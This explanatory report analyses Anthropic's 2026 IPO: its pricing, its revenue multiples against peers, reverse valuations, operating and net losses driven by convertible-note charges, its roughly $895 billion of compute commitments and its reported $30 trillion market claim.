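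The last possibility is that Anthropic could have charged more and chose not to. The first day's trading shows that some investors would have paid more than $83. Investors who received shares in the IPO had gained about $16 billion by the close, counting the over-allotment.

Underpricing can account for part of the $500 billion shortfall, but probably not all of it. If Anthropic had sold its shares at the first day's closing price, its fully diluted valuation would have been $1.75 trillion, halfway between the outcome and the forecast. Only the opening price of $111.50 would have brought the valuation to $2 trillion, and that price lasted less than a day and came from trading in a fraction of the company's shares. Nobody knows whether investors would have bought all 1.127 billion shares in the offering at that price.

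There is less evidence that the underpricing was deliberate. The 17% first-day gain was only slightly above the 10% to 15% that the Renaissance Capital strategist described as normal, and SpaceX's shares rose 19% on their first day. The banks may have started with a cautious range, as they often do, so that they could raise it later and suggest strong demand. But Anthropic went above its range when the orders came in, which it didn't need to do if it wanted to sell cheaply.

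Anthropic had reasons not to push for the highest possible price. It had more than $131 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, so it did not badly need a few billion more. Its staff could also sell some of their shares from the first day, and an early fall below $83 would have hurt both them and the new shareholders.

The lower price diluted existing holders more. Anthropic issued about 1.42 billion new shares to raise $117.6 billion, counting the private sale. At $111 a share, it could have raised the same amount with about 1.06 billion. The difference is about 2% of the company on a fully diluted basis. Amazon's stake shrank slightly too, because its notes convert into a fixed number of shares. The seven companies in the private sale gained from the lower price, because their $26 billion bought 313 million shares at $83, compared with about 234 million at $111.

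## Was 43 times revenue a high price?

Dina calculated the multiple of 43 by dividing the backers' $2 trillion forecast by the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic had announced in May.

Forty-three times revenue is a high price by ordinary standards. The *Financial Times* later published a calculator that let readers value Anthropic by choosing a revenue figure and a multiple. The companies it showed for comparison had multiples starting at about 5, according to *It's the Silly Season on Wall Street* (Baker, 2026). But the multiple of 43 was based on an August valuation and revenue from May. On the $65 billion run rate reported for July, the multiple was 31.

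### How much the run rate flattered Anthropic

A run rate overstates a growing company's revenue for the year because it projects a whole year from the latest and best month. Anthropic's run rate had passed $9 billion by the end of 2025, but its revenue for that year was only about $4.6 billion, according to documents that Bloomberg saw and 董 described in *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*. OpenAI similarly expected to end 2026 with a run rate of about $70 billion but to book only half that much over the year. Companies can also choose which period to scale up to a full year, and some add up the next year's contracts instead. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University who publishes valuations of well-known companies, compared the focus on run rates to studying a kindergarten child's report card.

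Anthropic's second-quarter revenue supports the May figure. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts that revenue at $11.56 billion, or $46.2 billion annualized. May is the middle month of the quarter, so its run rate should be close to the quarter's average, and it was within 2%. This suggests that Anthropic had not based the figure on a few unusually good weeks. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 44% more than the May run rate implied.

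The multiple is much higher on revenue that Anthropic had already booked. Damodaran (2026), in *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives*, noted that revenue in the first half of 2026 was about fourteen times that of a year earlier. Together with the 2025 total, this puts revenue for the twelve months to June at roughly $20 billion, and $2 trillion is about 100 times that. Few investors would value a company growing this fast on the past year's sales, but the run rate is a better guide only if customers keep spending.

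The evidence is mixed on whether 43 times revenue was a high price. Armstrong (2026), in *Is Anthropic Worth $2 Trillion?*, reports from the S-1 that customers who were paying a year earlier were paying about nine times as much by September. The highest figure for any listed software company on a similar measure was a little under two times. However, Anthropic's measure excludes individual subscribers and counts only customers who meet its criteria.

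Armstrong also points out that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Anthropic therefore has to keep replacing its main products just to hold its run rate steady. In August and September, it also cut off customers who broke its usage rules, mostly AI developers training their own models on Claude's answers. These customers had brought in between 5% and 7% of its revenue.

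The way Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies also raises its reported revenue. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic records the full amount as revenue and treats Amazon's share as a cost. OpenAI records only the share it receives from partners such as Microsoft. According to 董, Bloomberg reported that investors tried to convert the two companies' figures to a common basis but lacked the information to do so. Either method is acceptable, but Anthropic's produces a lower revenue multiple than OpenAI's would.

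### The multiple under other measures of revenue

| Valuation | Revenue used | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (May private round) | $47 billion (May run rate) | 20.5 |
| $2 trillion | about $20 billion (twelve months to June) | about 100 |
| $2 trillion | $47 billion (May run rate) | 43 |
| $2 trillion | $65 billion (reported July run rate) | 31 |
| $2 trillion | $100–120 billion (run rate backers expected by December) | 17–20 |
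| $2 trillion | $190–200 billion (forecast for 2028) | about 10 |
| $1.5 trillion (offer price) | $67.8 billion (third quarter times four) | 22 |
| $1.5 trillion (offer price) | about $35 billion (twelve months to September) | 43 |

The actual offer price of $83 also valued Anthropic at about 43 times its revenue over the previous twelve months. SpaceX sold its shares in June at 94.5 times its 2025 revenue, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

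The offer price valued Anthropic at 22 times current revenue, close to the 20.5 times in the May private round. The valuation rose 55% between May and November, while revenue rose 44%, so most of the increase came from higher sales.

Bankers usually subtract a company's cash from its valuation before calculating the multiple, because a buyer of the shares also gets a claim on the cash. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and received nearly $118 billion more from the share sales in November. Subtracting the June amount from the May valuation gives a multiple of about 18, as does subtracting both amounts from the November valuation.

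But investors got less growth for that multiple in November. Revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, when the private round took place, and 47% in the third. On the other hand, buyers in the IPO could read published accounts and sell their shares at any time, which usually makes investors willing to pay more.

### Why banks used revenue for 2028

The lowest multiple in the table is based on Anthropic's own forecast for 2028. Wang reported that bankers and investors relied on that forecast because profit, the usual measure for an established company, was of little use in valuing Anthropic. The company was spending heavily on computing power, training and staff, but investors expected those costs to take up a smaller share of revenue as it grew. The next section covers its profits and losses.

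Besides Cerebras, Wang's sources cited SpaceX as a precedent for looking so far ahead, since its pre-IPO projections extended to 2029.

Neither precedent shows that the method produces a safe price. Cerebras sold its shares at $185 in May, and they closed at $311 on the first day, but by 2 September they had fallen just below the offer price, AllMind found. SpaceX's shares were offered at $135 but traded below $105 in early August, according to 鲍 in *Anthropic拟向投资者披露超30万亿美元市场潜力*. Both stocks later rose back above their offer prices.

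A multiple of ten times 2028 revenue also makes the price look lower than it is, because buyers have to wait for that revenue. To earn 10% a year, buyers at a $2 trillion valuation would need the company to be worth about $2.4 trillion two years later. That is 12 to 13 times the forecast revenue, so Anthropic's shares would still need a high multiple in 2028, when its growth would probably be slower.

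The forecast looked achievable even after the slowdown. Anthropic was taking in about $68 billion a year in the third quarter, and it would need to grow by nearly 5% a month from there to book $195 billion in 2028. The lower estimate of its growth in August and September was 4% to 5% a month. Anthropic had also booked $11.56 billion in the second quarter, beating the projection of at least $10.9 billion that Wang reported. The more optimistic case from Cape Fear Advisors has revenue reaching about $193 billion within a year, well ahead of the company's schedule.

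But 5% a month is about 80% a year, and growth usually slows as a company gets bigger. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s record IPO valuation target risks tragedy if AI hype implodes* (2026) warned that a price war or competition from open-source models could keep Anthropic from meeting the forecast.

### Palantir, Nebius and other comparisons

A price of 43 times revenue looked like a discount next to Palantir and Nebius, which were at about 55 times, and the headline of Dina's article presented it as one.

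However, the comparison mixed two kinds of revenue. Wang's multiple of 53 for Palantir uses the revenue expected for all of 2026. On that basis, SpaceX and Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, were both at 41.6. In June, Rolfes (2026) estimated in *Anthropic*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, that Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be $35 billion to $44 billion. A $2 trillion valuation was 45 to 57 times that, so Anthropic would have been about as expensive as Palantir.

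The comparison became more favourable as the year went on. Anthropic had booked $33.2 billion in revenue by the end of September. Revenue for 2026 will be about $50 billion if the fourth quarter matches the third, and about $58 billion if it grows by another 47%. On those figures, the multiple is 34 to 40 at $2 trillion and 26 to 30 at the offer price, which is well below Palantir's multiple in August.

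Even when revenue is measured over the same period, two companies should have the same revenue multiple only if investors expect similar margins, growth and risk from both. A revenue multiple equals the profit margin times the price-to-earnings ratio. At 43 times revenue, a company with a 30% margin trades at about 143 times its profit, and a company with a 10% margin trades at 430 times.

Anthropic was growing much faster than the others. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of the same period in 2025, whereas in February Palantir had reported growth of 70%. But Anthropic's costs and risks were less attractive. Damodaran found that Anthropic spent 48% of its revenue on computing power in the latest quarter shown in the prospectus. Palantir, which mainly sells software, has no expense on that scale. A quarter of Anthropic's revenue came from five customers.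 Nebius is an odd comparison because it rents out computing power, which Anthropic has to buy.

OpenAI was the company most comparable to Anthropic. Rolfes put its private valuation at 26 to 34 times its run rate in June, compared with 20.5 for Anthropic, though some of the gap arises because the two companies count revenue differently. Avery Marquez of Renaissance Capital told Fortune in August that whichever of the two filed first would set the benchmark for those that followed. Anthropic filed first, so its investors had to set a price when OpenAI had no listed shares and had not published its accounts.

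Even a good comparison only shows what investors are paying for similar shares. Damodaran distinguishes this kind of "pricing" from valuing a company on the cash it is likely to produce, and predicted that investors would price, rather than value, both Anthropic and OpenAI in their IPOs. If AI shares in general are overpriced, a company with the same multiple is too. Such multiples can also fall quickly. Palantir's shares dropped 11% in one day after it reported its 70% growth.

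The answer can also depend on which companies Anthropic is compared with. With $50 billion of revenue, Anthropic would be worth almost $2.7 trillion at Palantir's multiple of 53 and only $250 billion at the lowest multiple in the *Financial Times* calculator.

### What Anthropic would have to earn

Baker objected that the calculator leaves out costs. If Anthropic had $300 billion in revenue, a multiple of 5 would make it worth $1.5 trillion, even if its costs were also $300 billion and it made no profit.

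A reverse valuation starts from the price and works out the profit that would justify it. Suppose a buyer at $2 trillion wants to earn 10% a year for five years. Anthropic would then have to be worth $2 trillion × 1.1⁵, or about $3.22 trillion, in late 2031. If investors at that point pay 25 times yearly profit, which is near the bottom of the range Fortune used in August for companies in the Nasdaq 100, Anthropic would need a yearly profit of about $129 billion. At a 30% profit margin, that would require about $430 billion of yearly revenue.

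That profit would be about two-thirds higher than Amazon's in its latest financial year. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 45% a year for five years, to more than six times its third-quarter level.

At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the same method requires Anthropic to be worth $2.42 trillion in 2031, with a profit of $97 billion and revenue of about $322 billion, which means revenue growth of 37% a year. If Anthropic meets its 2028 revenue forecast, revenue must then grow about 30% a year until 2031 to justify $2 trillion, but only 18% a year to justify $1.5 trillion.

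The calculation leaves out dividends and new shares. Anthropic is unlikely to pay large dividends while it is growing fast, but it will probably keep paying its staff partly in stock. If the new stock adds 2% to the number of shares each year, the profit Anthropic needs rises by about 10%.

The revenue Anthropic would need also depends heavily on its profit margin. At a 30% margin, a $1.5 trillion valuation requires $322 billion of revenue. At 40%, the same revenue could justify $2 trillion. At 20%, even $1.5 trillion would require $483 billion.

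Two published reverse valuations were more demanding. In his August slides, *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran assumed a 10% return and a 30% margin after tax. He calculated that to justify a $2 trillion valuation, Anthropic would need nearly $1.2 trillion of revenue if the AI market took ten years to mature, and nearly $2 trillion if it took fifteen. Rolfes found in June that even the $965 billion valuation required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue by 2030.

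These results differ from the five-year calculation largely because they put a lower value on the company's later profits. Damodaran's figures imply that investors will pay about 14 times profit once the market has matured. Rolfes assumes a 12% return and 3% annual cash flow growth after 2030, which gives a multiple of about 11. The table shows the five-year calculation with these multiples, keeping the 10% return and 30% margin.

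| Price-to-earnings ratio in 2031 | Revenue needed at $2 trillion | Revenue needed at $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $430 billion | $322 billion |
| 14 | $767 billion | $575 billion |
| 11 | $976 billion | $732 billion |

The multiples in the lower two rows are probably too low for 2031. Damodaran applies his after ten or fifteen years, when a company should be growing slowly. Rolfes assumes that Anthropic's revenue grows by 62% to 73% a year until 2030 and by 3% after that, but a company that had just been growing that fast would almost certainly trade at more than 11 times its profit. Still, 25 is generous if Anthropic is no longer growing fast by then, because it is an average for large technology companies, many of which are still expanding.

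### What analysts thought it was worth

Damodaran published a full valuation two days after the S-1 came out. He valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, assuming its revenue would approach $1 trillion by 2036, according to 金融界's *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). His figure was within about 1% of the valuation at the offer price three weeks later. The match is less impressive than it looks, because his 2036 revenue estimates ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best, and Reuters had already reported that some investors were discussing a $1.5 trillion valuation.

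Morningstar, the investment research company that owns PitchBook, was somewhat more positive. Its analyst Malik Ahmed Khan valued the shares at $92 each, or about $1.7 trillion for the whole company (Mawson, 2026, *Anthropic lists with a bang, then market blinks*). His optimistic case was $188 a share, or about $3.4 trillion fully diluted.

In June, Rolfes's central range was $550 billion to $875 billion and his optimistic range was $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion. So Morningstar's central estimate in November was higher than its subsidiary's optimistic estimate five months earlier. Anthropic had reported two quarters of strong sales in the meantime, but the analysts may also have used different methods.

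The early backer who told Tully that the shares would trade at $2.3 trillion to $2.4 trillion expected open models to push AI prices down, but he thought usage would grow enough to make up for it. He said Anthropic "can afford to slow down and still have huge value". By the five-year calculation, a $2.35 trillion valuation requires about $505 billion of revenue, or growth of nearly 50% a year. That is much slower than Anthropic's recent pace, but the company would have to sustain it for years. Armstrong thought Anthropic would have to make better models than everyone else more or less indefinitely even to belong among trillion-dollar companies.

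The lowest published valuation, under $1 billion, came from Ludovic Phalippou, who has written a book on valuing private companies. *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (Phalippou, 2026) offered no model to support it. Anthropic had more than a hundred times that amount in cash, so the figure is hard to take literally. Phalippou argued that nobody can forecast the distant cash flows of a company whose main product is so new, and that "the inputs usually matter far more than the mathematics". The reverse valuations support the second point, since changing the final price-to-earnings ratio from 25 to 11 more than doubles the revenue Anthropic needs.

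## Is Anthropic making or losing money?

Anthropic was close to breaking even when it listed, if we count only the costs of running the business. In the first nine months of 2026 it took in $33.2 billion and spent about $34.5 billion, an operating loss of roughly $1.3 billion. Its net loss, which also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of its debts, was $104 billion, more than three times its revenue.

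Commentators drew opposite conclusions from these accounts. Mowshowitz wrote that "Anthropic is profitable", because its operations had brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year and he considered the net loss only a revaluation. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) based its conclusion on the net loss. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that it expected to keep losing money.

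### Revenue and costs up to September 2026

Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.6 billion, about twelve times its 2024 revenue. Its net loss for 2025 was $42 billion, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge, according to a Reuters report cited in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). The other $8 billion includes the operating loss. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had $1.2 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $2.1 billion, so it spent about $2.75 for every dollar it took in.

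*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, which means Anthropic spent about $1.04 for every dollar of revenue. The loss came from the first quarter, and Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second.

| | January–March 2026 | April–June | July–September | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
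| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion | $33.2 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | about 135% | 144% | 47% | – |
| Operating result | –$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | –$0.6 billion | –$1.3 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | –$0.6 billion | +$2.2 billion | +$2.5 billion | +$4.1 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | –13% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

Some October coverage gives slightly worse third-quarter figures, with revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11%. Bloomberg reported those figures before Anthropic filed its full-quarter results on 2 November.

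Growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentages, with revenue rising by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the third-quarter increase by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain very little of the slowdown. Mowshowitz thought Claude had done poorly for a while compared with rival models, and mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. The fourth-quarter results will be the first test of either explanation.

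Operating costs rose by 65% in the third quarter, faster than revenue, mainly because of computing. Computing cost about $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, according to 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), compared with Damodaran's figure of 48% for the previous quarter. About 80 cents of every extra dollar of revenue therefore went on computing.

Anthropic had run short of computing capacity. Rijo reports that the company attributed its operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power bought under short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. The short-term contracts could account for the whole fall in the adjusted margin, assuming Anthropic bought little short-term capacity in the second quarter. At a margin of 19%, adjusted profit would have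 been about $0.8 billion higher, and Anthropic would have saved that much if the same capacity had cost a sixth less under long-term contracts.

Serving customers accounts for less than half of Anthropic's computing bill. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts the cost of serving them at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, or about 15% of revenue, down from roughly 85% a year earlier. Kahn gives another $9.7 billion for research and development, but the quarterly accounts suggest that $9.7 billion is the entire computing bill, including the $2.4 billion.

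One of the better arguments for calling Anthropic profitable is that it earns a great deal on each sale and chooses to spend the money on training new models. But most of its revenue comes from its newest models, so it could not stop training for long without losing much of that income.

### The charge on convertible notes

Most of the net loss comes from convertible notes, mainly ones that Amazon holds. A charge for the rising value of these notes and a few similar instruments made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, and $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion loss in the third quarter.

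Suppose a start-up borrows $10 and lets the lender swap the loan for five shares at any time. The shares are worth $2 each, so the loan is worth $10 either way. A few years later the shares are worth $20 each. The lender could now swap the loan for $100 of shares, so the loan is worth $100, and the start-up has to record a $100 debt in its accounts. Its debts have risen by $90 and its assets haven't changed, so it books a $90 loss even though no money has left its bank account.

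If the lender then takes the shares, the $100 debt disappears and the start-up still pays no cash. If the share price drops to $12 instead, the note is worth $60 and the start-up records a $40 gain. The charge is therefore largest when investors become more optimistic about the company.

The other shareholders do bear a cost, however. Suppose they own 95 shares and the start-up is worth $2,000 before it settles the loan. With an ordinary loan, the start-up would repay $10, leaving the shareholders with $1,990. With the convertible note, the lender gets five of the 100 shares, leaving the other shareholders with $1,900. They are $90 worse off, which is the amount of the charge.

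Amazon's notes work the same way. Amazon can convert the remaining $6.2 billion of principal into 1.84 billion shares, at an average of $3.37 each. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) gives the conversion prices as about $2.09 or $5.05, depending on when Amazon made the loan. At the offer price, the shares were worth about $147 billion more than the principal. Anthropic's other shareholders bear that cost, though Amazon lent much of the money in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic was a far riskier company.

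The fully diluted valuation already includes Amazon's 1.84 billion shares, so an investor who uses it and also subtracts the charge from Anthropic's profits would count the same cost twice. The basic market value leaves out some of those shares, so an investor who uses it has less reason to ignore the notes.

The charge and the operating loss account for about $73.1 billion of the first-half net loss. The remaining $7.6 billion came from other items outside operations, such as interest, tax and financing costs. These items came to only about $0.8 billion in the third quarter, so most of the $7.6 billion was probably not a regular expense.

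The final prospectus shows that the charges are not over, because most of the notes were not due to convert at the IPO. Cape Fear Advisors found that only 293 million of the 1.84 billion shares were due to convert then, and the other 1.55 billion remain tied to notes. Amazon can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%, and it chose not to waive that limit. Mowshowitz, by contrast, considered the notes "de facto converted", which would mean the charges were over.

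The limit applies to a "partially diluted" share count, according to 董 in *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*, so Amazon can own 14.6% of the existing shares without breaching it. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 12% of about 16.1 billion, which is well above the number of existing shares. Amazon can convert more notes at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the limit, for example after Anthropic issues new shares or Amazon sells some of its own. Anthropic has to repay any notes left at maturity in cash.

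Until then, every $1 change in the share price from one quarter-end to the next will change Anthropic's net result by about $1.5 billion. Before the IPO there was no market price to use, and *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued the same notes $15.7 billion higher than Anthropic, whose estimate was about $71 a share. If Anthropic's shares end December at $92, the fourth-quarter charge on the remaining notes will be about $33 billion, and at $120 it will be about $76 billion. A sharp fall in the share price would produce a gain instead, so Anthropic could report a very large net profit in a quarter when its business was doing badly.

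### What the adjusted profit leaves out

Anthropic's adjusted operating profit excludes the notes, as any operating figure does. It also excludes employees' stock pay and non-cash charitable donations, which together came to about $2.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $3.0 billion in the third quarter. The donation match was nearly $2.0 billion of the third-quarter amount, so stock pay was about $1.1 billion, or 6% of revenue.

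The donation match is easier to leave out than stock pay, since Anthropic could presumably end the programme without losing customers. Anthropic has to pay its staff, and those who accept shares would otherwise want more cash. The new shares also dilute other shareholders. If we leave out the match but count stock pay, Anthropic made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, an 8% margin. That is probably the fairest single figure for the quarter, and it is well below the 15% that Anthropic prefers.

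A forecast of Anthropic's profits should include future stock awards to employees, because the fully diluted share count doesn't include them. An investor who uses that count has already allowed for the options and awards employees now hold, which is a reasonable argument for leaving out stock pay too.

The $1.1 billion may also be too low. Companies generally record a stock award at its value on the day they grant it and spread that cost over the years the employee has to work for it. Anthropic granted many of its awards when its shares were much cheaper. At the offer price, the 1.07 billion shares it had promised were worth about $89 billion.

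Cash flow depends less on accounting judgements than profit does. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. It was the first time the figure had been positive. About $2.3 billion of the difference between this cash flow and the operating loss came from the two costs that Anthropic did not pay in cash. Most of the rest must have come from items such as interest and the timing of payments. The cash flow figure excludes spending on equipment, which matters more as Anthropic begins to build its own data centres.

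Anthropic may also be able to put off part of its rent in future. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes $42 billion of notes from the chip maker Broadcom that cover rent on chips. The 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash as it accrues. This would help cash flow at first, but a dollar of rent put off for five years would cost $1.54.

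### $895 billion of compute commitments

By the end of June, Anthropic had spent only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised from investors. Its net losses since the start of 2025 totaled about $123 billion, so only a small part of them was cash.

At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion available, including a credit line. If that credit line was the $15 billion facility it had been arranging that month, its own cash was about $132 billion. The November share sales, including the over-allotment and the private sale, added $117.6 billion before fees and brought that cash to roughly $249 billion.

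Its compute commitments are much larger. Mowshowitz put them at about $800 billion in October, but the total rose to $895.4 billion in the amended filing. Press estimates ranged from $518 billion upwards, partly because some writers left out leases and partly because Anthropic kept signing contracts. Its commitment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

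The payments run until 2045, but half are due by the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives $69.8 billion for the year from October 2026 and about $447.5 billion in total by the end of 2030. The payments therefore average about $116 billion a year from late 2027 through 2030, and about $30 billion a year after that. In the third quarter, Anthropic was spending on computing at a rate of about $40 billion a year.

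A few suppliers will receive most of the money, and several of them also own Anthropic shares.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about $125.2 billion | five years | lease |
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | to July 2033 | due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | to 2029 | either side can cancel with 90 days' notice |
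| Amazon | at least $110 billion | to April 2036 | due whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Oracle | over $100 billion | – | – |
| Microsoft | at least $47.2 billion | to June 2033 | – |

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the Google and Amazon terms, and Cape Fear Advisors gives the amounts for Broadcom and Microsoft. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) describes the SpaceX contract, and *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the Oracle figure.

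About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion total is less firm, because Anthropic can end those contracts or because they begin only if certain conditions are met. The SpaceX contract probably accounts for more than half of this. The remaining $682 billion is much harder to get out of. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts that set no fixed dollar amount.

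Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic itself has. Customers who pay by usage brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months, and many can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come at the end of June. That would cover less than two months of its commitments over the next year. Anthropic has been offering business customers lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

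By a rough calculation, Anthropic could pay its bills until about the end of 2030 even if its revenue stopped growing. This assumes that revenue stays at its third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year, that cash costs other than computing stay at about $18 billion a year, and that Anthropic pays all its commitments up to 2030 but buys no other computing power. It would then spend about $237 billion more than it takes in, and it has about $249 billion after the November share sales. After 2030, the yearly commitments drop sharply.

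If revenue fell by a fifth and stayed there, Anthropic would run out of cash around the middle of 2030. Cancelling the SpaceX contract could save more than the lost revenue, but Anthropic would have less capacity to train models and serve customers. Anthropic might also find it harder to raise money. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so that money could be unavailable just when Anthropic needed it.

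The commitments are therefore unlikely to bankrupt Anthropic soon, but they could be disastrous for its shareholders. People who bought at a $1.5 trillion valuation would own a company that had stopped growing and used up nearly all its cash.

Anthropic's profit margins might be thin even if it grows strongly. If it reaches its forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion of revenue in 2028, its $116 billion of commitments for that year would equal about 60% of revenue, a slightly larger share than computing took in the third quarter. For a 30% profit margin, all other costs could be no more than about 10% of revenue. In the third quarter they were about 27%, even excluding stock pay and donations. Some of the spending may be on equipment, whose cost Anthropic would spread over several years, so the reported margin could be higher.

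Signing fewer contracts is also risky, as the third quarter showed. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to Deutscher. Over 15 months, demand doubles if it grows 5% a month and quadruples if it grows 10% a month. Anthropic's growth in August and September could have been close to either rate. If it books too little, it has to rent expensive capacity for a few months or turn customers away, while booking too much could leave it paying for idle machines into the 2030s.

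## How did Anthropic arrive at a market of more than $30 trillion?

Anthropic can comfortably afford its compute commitments only if demand for AI keeps growing for years. On 25 August 2026, less than two weeks after the first reports of the $2 trillion forecast, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company would probably tell investors its total addressable market (TAM) was more than $30 trillion. A TAM is the yearly revenue a company would have if it won all of the market it says it could serve.

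The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said Anthropic was still discussing the plan and the figure could change, according to 鲍. Chang (2026) wrote in *Anthropic prepares IPO pitch centered on a $30 trillion AI market* that the number was part of Anthropic's case for a high valuation and continued heavy spending on infrastructure.

### Counting wages instead of software budgets

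The usual way to estimate a market is to add up what customers already spend on similar products. For a company that sells AI to businesses, business software is the obvious starting point. Fried reports that the technology analyst Ben Bajarin put yearly spending on business software outside China at almost $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic reportedly based its estimate on all the work that AI models could complete, which means counting the value of human labour. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, gives this as the reason the estimate is so large.

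Suppose a firm pays an accountant $80,000 a year and spends $500 on the accountant's software. The usual method counts the $500. If AI could do half of the accountant's work, the labour method counts $40,000, or 80 times as much.

The total depends heavily on what "could" means. If a model drafts a contract but a lawyer has to correct it, whoever makes the estimate must decide how much of the work the model did. They must also decide whether to assume today's models or the better ones Anthropic expects to build.

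Fred Hickey, editor of the investment newsletter The High-Tech Strategist, compared the claimed market with the annual output of the US economy, which is $32.5 trillion. World output is a fairer comparison because Anthropic sells in many countries. *Anthropic's $30 trillion market size estimate is outlandish* (Nolan, 2026) puts world output at about $120 trillion, so the claimed market is about a quarter of it.

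Workers receive roughly half of the world's income by common estimates, which makes $30 trillion about half of everything the world pays for labour. Much of the world's labour pay is for farming, building, nursing and other physical work that a language model can't do by itself. For the market to be that large, AI would probably have to be capable of nearly all office work, or of a good deal of work that it can't do yet.

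The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion last year, less than a twelfth of the claimed market. That figure probably leaves out Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which are among the largest companies most people would call technology firms, because index compilers usually put them in other sectors. Adding them would narrow the gap, but the claimed market would still be several times larger.

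### From the August plan to the October prospectus

The August reports describe what Anthropic planned to tell investors, which may differ from what the S-1 of 26 October says about the size of the market. Mowshowitz drew ten main points from a close reading of the S-1, and none of them is a market size. That is only weak evidence that Anthropic dropped the figure, since ten points leave out most of a long document. Whether the figure appears in the S-1 matters because a company can face lawsuits over misleading statements in its prospectus. It is safest to treat the $30 trillion as a figure that unnamed people described to a newspaper.

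Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If the plan works, AI will be able to do more and more work, and any market that Anthropic measures by the work AI can do will keep growing. But its rivals' models would probably be improving too.

The S-1 also contains a more modest argument for a large market. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, each pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. In the third quarter, those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic. "We are so early," Bajarin wrote. Unlike the $30 trillion, this figure comes from actual sales. At that level of spending, large companies could pay Anthropic several times as much without much strain on their budgets, though they may not want to.

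### Uber, WeWork and SpaceX

Anthropic was not the first company to claim a market far larger than its industry.

| Company | Year | Claimed market | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeWork | 2019 | $3 trillion | office costs of about 255 million potential members |
| Uber | 2019 | $6 trillion | all travel by private car and public transport |
| SpaceX | 2026 | $28.5 trillion | $26.5 trillion for AI and $2 trillion for everything else |
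| Anthropic | 2026 | over $30 trillion (reported plan) | all work that AI models could complete |

Uber's method is the closest to Anthropic's. Uber put a price on every mile people travelled, including the miles they drove in their own cars, although most drivers did not plan to pay anyone for those trips. Some analysts at the time called the result aggressive marketing. Uber has since become large and profitable, but its 2024 revenue was about $44 billion, less than 1% of the market it had claimed five years earlier.

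WeWork, which rented out shared offices, claimed a $3 trillion market in its planned public offering, then abandoned the offering. It went public two years later by merging with a listed company, and went bankrupt in 2023. Companies that claim huge markets can succeed or fail, so the claim is little help in predicting which.

In May, SpaceX described its market as the largest in human history that a company could pursue. AI, which SpaceX sells through xAI, made up about 93% of that market. Before SpaceX's listing, the finance professor Aswath Damodaran told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company's AI estimate had reached the limits of what was reasonable and was starting to exceed them. Anthropic's figure is at least $3.5 trillion higher than that estimate.

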